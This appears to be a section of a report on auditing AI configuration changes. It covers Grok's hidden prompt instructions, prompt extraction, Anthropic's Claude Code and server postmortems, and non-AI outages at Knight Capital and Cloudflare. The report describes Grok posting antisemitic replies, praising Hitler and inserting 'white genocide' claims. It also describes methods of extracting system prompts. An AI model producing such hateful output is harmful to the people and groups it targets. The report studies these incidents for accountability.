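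The insurer can correct its filter by restoring the recorded threshold. Copilot's customers had no setting to restore, and saving the same policy again would presumably not have helped. They could only wait for Microsoft to fix the problem or, if they knew which two folders were affected, move sensitive messages out of them.

An affected company's policy history is still accurate for those weeks, but it is incomplete. An investigator who relied on it alone would probably conclude that Copilot could not have read a confidential draft on 28 January. The investigator would also need Microsoft's notice CW1226324, which would be in the company's repository only if someone had saved a copy.

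## A published prompt repository and the live prompt: Grok in 2025

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company began publishing Grok's prompts in a GitHub repository, grok-prompts. IT-Online quotes xAI's promise that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

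That is a promise that the log is complete. Outsiders can rarely test this, but in July xAI itself quoted instructions that Grok had been running and that were not in the repository.

### The missing instructions

On 8 July, the @grok bot, which answers people who tag it on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained the episode late on 11 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced it to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed an "upstream code path", apparently a part of the program that prepares a request before the model sees it, and unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

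*Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, lists 11 added instructions. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the text to see how the replies changed, and concluded that three of the instructions made Grok echo hateful posts in the same thread. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people, another was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

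On 12 July, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He called xAI's way of updating the repository a "manual process" and urged the company to automate it. Gruber (2025) added that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after the May incident.

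Repeating Willison's search with the whole sentence could miss the line, because xAI's statement gives it once as "You tell like it is" and once as "You tell it like it is". A search for a short phrase is more likely to find it.

Some of the added text had appeared publicly before. In May, TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the newly published instructions described Grok as "extremely skeptical", and the July text used the same words. The 11 instructions may therefore have come from a variant of the published prompt, perhaps one that xAI had retired before it opened the repository.

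### The dates

| Pacific time | Change | In the public repository? |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 July | New line tells Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | Code update adds the deprecated instructions | No |
| 8 July, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables the @grok bot | Not a prompt change |
| By 15 July | New instructions about Grok's identity and opinions | Yes |

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, dates the first change to the 4 July holiday weekend. News outlets were already covering the published prompt by the morning of 8 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes complaints about another new instruction, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

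So when the antisemitic posts appeared, outsiders could see a recent change that looked like a plausible cause. Willison's *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, a page collecting his writing on the subject, includes his "best guess" of 10 July that the published lines were the root of the problem, and his correction two days later. The guess was reasonable, but a reader who mistakes an incomplete history for a complete one will tend to blame the latest change in it.

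xAI's explanation fits the dates better, since the worst posts came within hours of the code update. xAI's treatment of the published line fits too. TechYes reports that the company removed the "politically incorrect" instruction and then restored it within days, which would be strange if its tests had shown that line to be the cause. Still, nobody outside xAI could repeat the ablations. Willison also relays an objection from Ian Bicking, a fellow programmer, that other companies' models can't be pushed that far by a prompt, so the model itself probably bears some of the blame.

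The mid-July fixes did reach GitHub. Grok 4, a new model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's views. Willison (2025) found a commit for each problem. One required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". The other, in a separate file, added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, which xAI later extended with the words "even when asked".

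xAI was therefore publishing some very small edits that month. The dates on those commits aren't firm evidence even of when the text entered the repository, because the person making a commit can choose its date.

### Why a template is not a prompt

The published files are templates in Jinja, a language for text with blanks and optional passages. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces, in Chinese translation, a Grok 3 file from the first release in May. When a request arrives, the program decides which passages to include. Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* shows four of the variables that it uses:

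- `disable_search` removes the line about searching the web and X.
- `enable_memory` adds a passage about remembering earlier conversations.
- `has_memory_management` selects one of two ways to explain how users can delete memories.
- `is_mobile` changes a word in one of those explanations from "click" to "tap".

The search line can be present or absent. The memory passage has four possible forms: absent, present without the management feature, and present with it in a "click" or a "tap" version. These few lines can therefore produce

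$$2 \times (1 + 1 + 2) = 8$$

different texts from one file with one commit hash. The differences here are mostly harmless, but a template could switch a safety instruction on or off in the same way. As with Gatekeeper's rollouts, an investigator would need the values used for each request, or a record of the finished prompt, such as the hashes of prompts logged for WhatsApp's Private Processing.

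Updating the repository automatically might not have exposed the July text either. A script that copied the template to GitHub whenever it changed would have had nothing new to copy on the night of 7 July, because the program added the old instructions by another route. In the function for effective configuration, the repository revision $R$ stayed the same while the program $f$ changed. To catch that change, xAI would have had to record the assembled prompt just before it went to the model.

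### What the repository covered

Even a full set of templates would leave out some of what shapes a reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists what the grok-prompts repository contained in November 2025.

| Part of the service | In grok-prompts? |
|---|---|
| Grok 3, and Grok 4 on grok.com and X | Yes |
| The @grok bot and the "Grok Explain" feature on X | Yes |
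| Text that xAI places before the prompts of API customers | Yes |
| Personas such as the companion "Ani" | Not in the institute's list |
| A user's own instructions and stored memories | No, since they differ for each person |

The API entry is unusual in disclosing what the supplier adds, which companies building on a rented model often can't see. The personas are a larger omission. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was accidentally exposing their prompts, including those for a therapist and for a character instructed to promote conspiracy theories. Reading only the main chat prompt would have given someone a poor idea of what users of that character received.

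Tool definitions are another part of the input. A copy of the Grok 4 prompt that Willison posted on GitHub (simonw, 2025) describes the model's abilities, such as editing images, in ordinary sentences. To call a tool, a model usually also needs a formal definition with the tool's name and the inputs it accepts. An engineer could change what Grok searches by editing a definition, without changing those sentences.

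Grok's behaviour could also change for reasons outside the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment of the output. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to be more open about such controls.

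### Asking the model for its prompt

Outsiders can get around a stale repository by asking the chatbot to print its instructions. This often works, because the model has the system prompt in front of it when it answers. But it writes out the copy in the same way as any other answer, so it can shorten or tidy the text. Three copies of the Grok 3 prompt, all extracted before xAI published its own, have different versions of one line:

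| Extracted | Line about uploaded files |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | "Analyze user-uploaded content (images, PDFs, text files, etc.)." |
| 27 April 2025 | "You can analyze content uploaded by users, including images, PDFs, text files, and more." |
| 4 May 2025 | "You can analyze content uploaded by user including images, pdfs, text files and more." |

The earliest, from Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), is clearly a summary under headings. The second comes from phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*. The last, from another Leaked System Prompts entry, is probably the closest to the original. Its grammatical slip, "uploaded by user", also appears in Willison's copy of the Grok 4 prompt, and a model is more likely to correct a slip like this than to invent it twice.

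The copies of 27 April and 4 May also differ after the line about searching the web. The first continues with a passage about memory, and the second with a line about generating images. The text alone doesn't show whether Grok skipped the memory passage the second time or the two people received different prompts. Different prompts are possible because the template xAI published later has an optional memory passage in exactly that place.

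A model with web access, when asked for its prompt, can also return a copy it found online. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault. When another user obtained some text, Willison noted that Heavy might have searched the web and found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4. Publishing a prompt makes this problem worse, since an extracted copy that matches the repository may have come from the repository. Switching off web search before the test prevents the model from looking up a copy.

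Repeated extraction helps show whether a prompt is genuine. When Willison extracted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode, several approaches produced the same text, and he concluded that it was probably genuine. He also tested for hidden text without relying on the model to quote it. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, then supplied his own system prompt, "speak french", and got the right date in French. Something other than his prompt was evidently supplying the date, whatever its exact wording. Repeated tests of a model's outputs, like those that detected a change on one Grok endpoint, also don't require the model to quote its prompt.

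An extracted copy is therefore better evidence that an instruction exists than that one doesn't. If several people had separately extracted the line about offending the politically correct on 8 July, with search off, that would have been good evidence that the repository was incomplete. Failing to extract it would have been only weak evidence that the live prompt didn't contain it. xAI's statement was stronger evidence than any extraction, because the company had access to the code and an interest in its repository looking complete.

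### The repository in 2026

LatestLY's *Grok Explains Why It Stopped Replying to Users on July 8* (2025) quotes xAI's promise to publish the @grok bot's new prompt. xAI kept updating its grok-prompts repository for some months, but at uneven intervals. In late October 2025, its GitHub page still listed 2 September as the date of the last change. The next update listed there was on 18 November. The encyclopedia article *Grok (chatbot)* dates the release of Grok 4.1 to the day before.

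That was still the latest update in September 2026, although xAI, whose page now uses the name SpaceXAI, had changed three of its other repositories that month. In the spring, *grok-prompts*, a page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, had already listed the last commit as six months old. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection made by outsiders, had since added prompts for Grok 4.2, and AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)* (2026) dates the release of Grok 4.6 to 12 August.

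xAI probably stopped updating the repository. If publication had become automatic, the company would have had to leave every covered prompt unchanged for ten months while it released new models. That is possible but much less likely, and xAI has apparently never announced an automatic process.

People still treat the files as current. In January 2026, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* used the repository's safety rules, which it noted were two months old, to explain how Grok was handling requests for abusive images. The rules may well have been live, but no one could confirm that from the repository.

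xAI has been more open with Grok Build, its coding agent. Willison found the agent's system prompts in the source code that the company released in July 2026, though as a single commit with no earlier history. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src dd04f397b1d0* (2026) recorded an update to a newer version on 30 July. A programmer who builds the agent from this source can see which prompt it sends. If it sends that prompt to xAI's servers, they could still add text of their own, as the API entry in grok-prompts shows.

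### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the system prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes to them. The Future of Life Institute counted three updates each to the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 by November 2025. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish its chat products' prompts, which suggests that he no longer counted the grok-prompts repository.

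Anthropic publishes its prompts on a web page rather than in a Git repository, which makes changes less convenient to check. Willison had a program split the page into files and commit them with invented dates so that he could compare versions on GitHub. His copy looks like an ordinary commit history, but Anthropic made none of the commits.

The prompts published on the page don't apply to Anthropic's API, and Future of Life Institute cites Willison's finding that they leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. If an edit to the search tool's description made Claude search the web more often, a reader comparing versions of the published prompts wouldn't see the edit.

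## Users and staff on different configurations: Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic's published prompts do not include those of Claude Code, its coding agent, an omission that Willison (2026) regrets in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. So when programmers complained in early 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, they had no official prompt history to check. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the decline to three changes that the company's engineers had released. A postmortem from September 2025 covers three faults on Anthropic's servers.

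Neither postmortem reports an unauthorised change, whereas xAI attributed Grok's behaviour in May 2025 to one. A complete log would have listed most of the changes involved, but explaining the complaints would also have required a record of which configuration served each request.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model through Anthropic's API. Each request includes a system prompt, the conversation so far and an effort level, which influences how long the model reasons before answering. All three changes altered what Claude Code sent. The API worked normally, so companies that called it from their own software were unaffected. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, also got worse because it runs on the same toolkit as Claude Code, according to a company statement quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?*

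| Change | Dates in the postmortem | Requests it reached | Did the release notes list it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, if the user had kept the default | Yes |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The same models, in sessions left idle for over an hour | No |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | The same models and Opus 4.7 | No |

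The first change deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default.

The release notes contradict the postmortem's end date for this change. The notes for 4 March, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, announce medium effort as the default for Max and Team subscribers. The 7 April release restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Pro and Max subscribers got it back only on 22 April, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. Anthropic's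 *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) also lists this change among that week's improvements. An investigator who relied on the postmortem would probably get the default wrong for a Max subscriber's request on 15 April.

The second change was supposed to save money for users returning to an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so its reasons for an edit are available on later turns. Anthropic caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity. Engineers decided that when a user came back after an hour, the program would clear the old reasoning once, leaving less text to process again.

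Because of a bug, the program cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current task. It became forgetful and repeated itself. The missing reasoning also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

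Anthropic calls these idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026) uses them routinely. He writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open and probably spends more time in them than in new sessions. Any session he opened before the fix would presumably have kept running the faulty code until he restarted it.

The length limit was an instruction to Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Engineers wrote it because Opus 4.7 is wordy, but the older models received it too. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations with a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is hard to notice, because two runs of the same configuration on a hypothetical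 test of 500 tasks with an 80% pass rate can easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance.

The changes overlapped differently for different customers, even among those who used Opus 4.6 throughout, kept the default effort and installed every update. Such a customer on a Team plan would have had medium effort on 1 April, none of the three problems on 12 April and the length limit on 18 April. One on a Max plan would have had medium effort on all three dates, plus the length limit on 18 April. On 1 April, either customer could also have triggered the caching bug by leaving a session idle for too long.

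### How two experiments hid the caching bug

The caching change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause of the bug, partly because of two unrelated experiments. One changed how the servers queue messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

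Anthropic doesn't explain how the queuing experiment interfered. If that experiment also suppressed the bug, a tester would have seen the fault only in a session that had been idle for an hour, was outside the queuing experiment and did not have the new display. That is one of $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. A tester who started from a fresh session with both experiments on and changed only one condition per test would have missed it. A change log could list both experiments and the caching change without showing that they interacted.

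Customers had even less information. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she found that Claude had begun editing code before researching it properly, and linked the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the setting affected only the display.

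InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out that the symptoms she described closely match the causes Anthropic later identified. She probably measured a real decline but attributed it to the wrong change, as Willison at first did with Grok. But she dated the decline from around February, before the first of the three changes, so the postmortem may not explain all of it.

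### What staff were testing

Many Anthropic employees used a version of Claude Code meant for trying out new features. Outsiders learned how it differed from the public version when Anthropic accidentally exposed the program's source code by including an internal debugging file in a routine update, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

*What we can all learn from the Claude Code source*, a blog post from 1 April 2026, describes separate system prompts for staff and customers. The customer prompt told Claude to go straight to the point and be extra concise. The staff prompt told it to act as a collaborator and already contained the limits of 25 and 100 words. *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, also by an outsider, puts the reduction from those limits at about 1.2% of output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces.

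The leak fits Anthropic's statement that it tested the limit for several weeks. It also suggests that staff tested the limit with different instructions from those customers had. Anthropic says the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so a good result with the staff prompt was weak evidence about the public one, although the public prompt may have changed between the leak and 16 April.

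After the investigation, Anthropic decided to have a larger share of its staff use the exact public build. Employees would then run into the same faults as customers and could report them internally. The commitment doesn't cover everyone, because some employees still have to try unfinished features first, as Facebook employees did with Gatekeeper.

Employees on the public build could still have had a different effective configuration from users, because the build is only part of it. The queuing experiment ran on the servers, so an employee might have stayed in it after switching builds. The default effort depended on the customer's plan. Feature flags could also have differed between two people on the same version. Anthropic's changelog for 6 March describes a fix for flags that the program stored on disk and never refreshed.

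### Three faults on the servers

The earlier postmortem, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), covers August and early September 2025. It explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, including Google's TPU chips, and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. The misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platform on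 16 September and to Bedrock on 18 September.

About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can reach many people because each person sends so many. If a fraction $q$ of requests goes astray independently, the chance that a user who sends $n$ requests is affected at least once is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

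With $q = 0.008$, that chance reaches 30% after 45 requests. But the errors weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing tends to keep a user's follow-up messages on the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

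The third fault involved a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The service then sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

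The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared could depend on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back there on 4 September. It rolled the code back on Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. It also rolled the code back on Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

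### Which faults a configuration history would have shown

| Fault | What the history could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | The load-balancing change of 29 August | That the change sent more requests to the wrong servers |
| Server misconfiguration | The faulty setting of 25 August | Which answers it corrupted |
| Compiler fault | Nothing, unless it also covered program code | The bug in the compiler |

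Of the faults, only the misconfiguration had a cause that the configuration history would clearly have recorded. Anthropic linked part of the decline to a deployment fairly early. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a status notice in which the company attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers to an update to its serving software, which it had already rolled back for Opus 4.1. If this was the misconfiguration, as the dates suggest, Sonnet 4 users kept getting corrupted answers for several more days.

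The load-balancing change would have been easy to find but also to dismiss, because it looked routine. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two, and Anthropic admits that it "lacked a clear way" to link the complaints to its recent changes. A compiler setting that allowed the mixed precision was on by default, so a history of every setting engineers changed might not have included it.

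### Linking a complaint to a configuration

A saved copy of every request Claude Code sent would have contained the evidence of the April faults, including the effort level, the instruction to discard reasoning and the system prompt. Customers gained some of the tools they needed to keep such a record while the problems were going on. According to Anthropic's changelog, a release on 27 March added a session identifier to each request, and one on 16 April added an option to log the full text of requests and responses. A customer who turned on that option the same day could have seen the length limit in the system prompt.

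Such a copy could also settle an argument about the fix. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the numeric limit. Both could be right, because the words the user quotes, "short and concise", are not in that limit, and the leaked customer prompt already asked for concise answers. Comparing requests from 19 and 21 April would show which lines Anthropic had removed.

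Customers' copies would not have helped with the server faults, because a misrouted request had the same text as any other. Anthropic would have had to record the server group, hardware type and program version that handled each request. This record needn't contain any of the conversation, so engineers could use it despite the privacy controls that restrict their access to users' conversations, which slowed the 2025 investigation.

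Suppose the company had kept such a record, and 60% of the complaints on 31 August were about requests handled by the wrong servers, which received 16% of the traffic. The complaint rate for those requests would be

$$\frac{0.60/0.16}{0.40/0.84} \approx 7.9$$

times the rate for the rest. An engineer could find that pattern by sorting complaints by server group, before anyone suspected the load balancer.

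### What changed afterwards

In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. In April 2026, it said it had been able to confirm immediately that its API and servers were unaffected. The new monitoring may have helped, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Its evaluations still didn't reproduce the faults in Claude Code at first.

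A smaller incident in between was easier to diagnose because it produced errors, which a monitoring program can count, rather than slightly worse answers, which look like any others. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) attributes about two hours of increased errors on 12 and 13 January to a configuration mismatch between servers, which overloaded some of them. The company published the cause the same day and said it had added safeguards against similar mismatches.

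Most of the April promises concerned testing changes before release. Anthropic said it would evaluate every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model and restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. Riskier changes would get a waiting period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also said it had built a tool to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. For code review, it promised to supply more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 had found the caching bug when given the related repositories.

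Some later evidence suggests that Anthropic evaluates prompt changes. *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (Ashley, 2026) reports that the company cut Claude Code's prompt by more than 80% for its Claude 5 models and found no measurable loss on internal coding evaluations. The length limit had also passed internal evaluations, so this result is reassuring only to the extent that the tests have become broader. Code review has apparently become more intensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Anthropic has apparently not published the share of staff who now use the public build.

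Default effort levels have also changed again. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* notes that Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, where Opus 5 defaulted to high. Anthropic states this in its public guide, but an app that has never set an effort level will still switch to medium when it moves to the new model. Its operator should log the level that applied, even when the app's settings leave it blank.

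BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026), a news digest, repeats an unconfirmed claim that an experiment in August made the "high" effort level behave like the old "low" for some Claude Code users. If that happened, a log that recorded only the level's name would not show the change.

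## Emergency changes and partial deployments: Knight Capital and Cloudflare

A deployment log usually records that engineers released a change, and readers tend to assume that every server received it. At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, one of eight share-trading servers missed a change in the summer of 2012, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These servers didn't run AI, but the same fault can affect any service that runs on several machines.

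### Seven servers out of eight

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the market to fill them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator (the SEC), describes how Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August 2012.

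The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Engineers reused Power Peg's old flag to switch on the new code. On any server that didn't have the new code, the flag would start Power Peg instead.

Power Peg had also become dangerous while it was idle. It used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop once the order was filled. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

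From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to the eighth server. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer detected when a parent order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to roughly 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

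Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Rolling back is usually a sensible first step, but the flag's meaning had changed along with the code, so engineers also needed to stop sending the flag.

The SEC identifies several checks that Knight lacked:

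- A second technician could have confirmed that all eight servers had the new code.
- SMARS had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those entering it.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. Senior staff watched the account grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limit.
- Technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

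A spot check might have missed the problem, since someone inspecting one server at random would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking the affected one. A deployment record describes only the instruction to deploy, unless it also lists the servers that should have the change and includes confirmation of the result from each.

Knight's written list of its risk controls also had gaps. Staff didn't add one trading desk until July 2012, nearly a year after the regulator's deadline, and reviewers had to find the missing systems before they could assess any controls. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when the same desk kept using weekend test data after trading resumed on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August 2012 losses.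 The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### A configuration file that a program wrote

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a file generated by software, whereas Knight's fault began when a person missed a step. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors and, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026), carries roughly 20% of global web traffic. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request, and customers write rules that block likely bots based on the score, much like a guardrail with a safety threshold.

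The model reads a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. A program rebuilt this file every five minutes from a database query, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of what went wrong (all times are UTC):

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of a second set of tables, which held the underlying data.
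2. The query asked for a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which database to look in. It now returned extra copies of the columns from the second set.
3. The file grew to more than 200 features. The software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200, well above the 60 or so in use.
4. The newer version of that software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

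Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. It says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Perhaps the file listed more features than the model used, or the query returned more than two copies of some columns.

Engineers took a long time to find the cause because the errors came and went. The permissions change was being applied to the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the whole network might recover or fail again. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too. By 13:37 they were working on restoring an earlier version of the file. They stopped the program at 14:24, inserted a good file by hand and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

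A program that runs every five minutes makes 288 files a day, too many for anyone to review. The query's text was the same on 18 November as the day before, so checking its commit history would not have revealed the problem. The permissions change was a deliberate edit, but to spot the problem, a reviewer would have had to know that a query in a different product relied on the old permissions. An investigator with both pieces of code would still need to know which part of the cluster had run the query to work out which file went out at 11:40. Signing the files wouldn't have helped, because the program would have put a valid signature on a bad file too.

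The practical answer is for operators to save the files themselves, each with its hash, the version of the query and the name of the machine that ran the query. AI services have similar files, such as a list of blocked phrases that a program compiles from recent abuse reports, or a threshold that it recalculates every night to keep the share of blocked messages steady. If a repository contains only the program, operators can't use it to find out which phrases were on the list on a given day.

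The older software's zero scores are a worrying precedent for AI filters. Cloudflare customers' rules treated a low score as a sign of a bot, so they blocked real visitors, who could complain. If an AI service's harm classifier returned zero for everything, a filter that blocks scores above 0.80 would let every response through without an error, and few users would object.

### The change that wasn't urgent

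On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was responding to an emergency. Researchers had just disclosed a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, that let attackers run their own programs on a server without logging in. TechInformed reports that the React team rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale.

Cloudflare's firewall looks for attacks by reading the start of each request. To catch more attempts to exploit the flaw, engineers began gradually rolling out an increase in the amount it could hold in memory, from 128 KB to 1 MB (Cloudflare, 2025). They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which updates every server within seconds.

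To turn it off, they followed the standard procedure and used a "killswitch" for firewall rules. They had used the killswitch in several incidents before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The older server software correctly skipped the rule, but because of a bug that had been in the code for years, it then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the software returned an error to the visitor.

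The change went out at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts. Engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The outage affected websites that used both the older software and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic.

So the housekeeping change went through a faster deployment process than the urgent one. An entry reading "disabled internal testing tool" would have been accurate but looked harmless.

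The larger limit caused the firewall to block more legitimate requests, so Cloudflare reversed the increase for paid plans, as Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) explains. Free plans kept the 1 MB limit, and paying customers can get it by asking the support team. An investigator who had read only the outage report might assume that 1 MB applied to all customers, when a paying customer's limit could depend on whether they had asked for the increase.

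### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare already had a safer way to release software, which Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues call Health Mediated Deployment in *Scaling with safety*. New software goes to Cloudflare's employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and the system reverts it automatically if measurements such as error rates get worse. Configuration changes skipped these stages. In *Code Orange*, a repair plan published on 19 December 2025, Cloudflare admitted that near-instant changes were useful but "rarely necessary", and promised staged releases for configuration on all production systems by the end of March.

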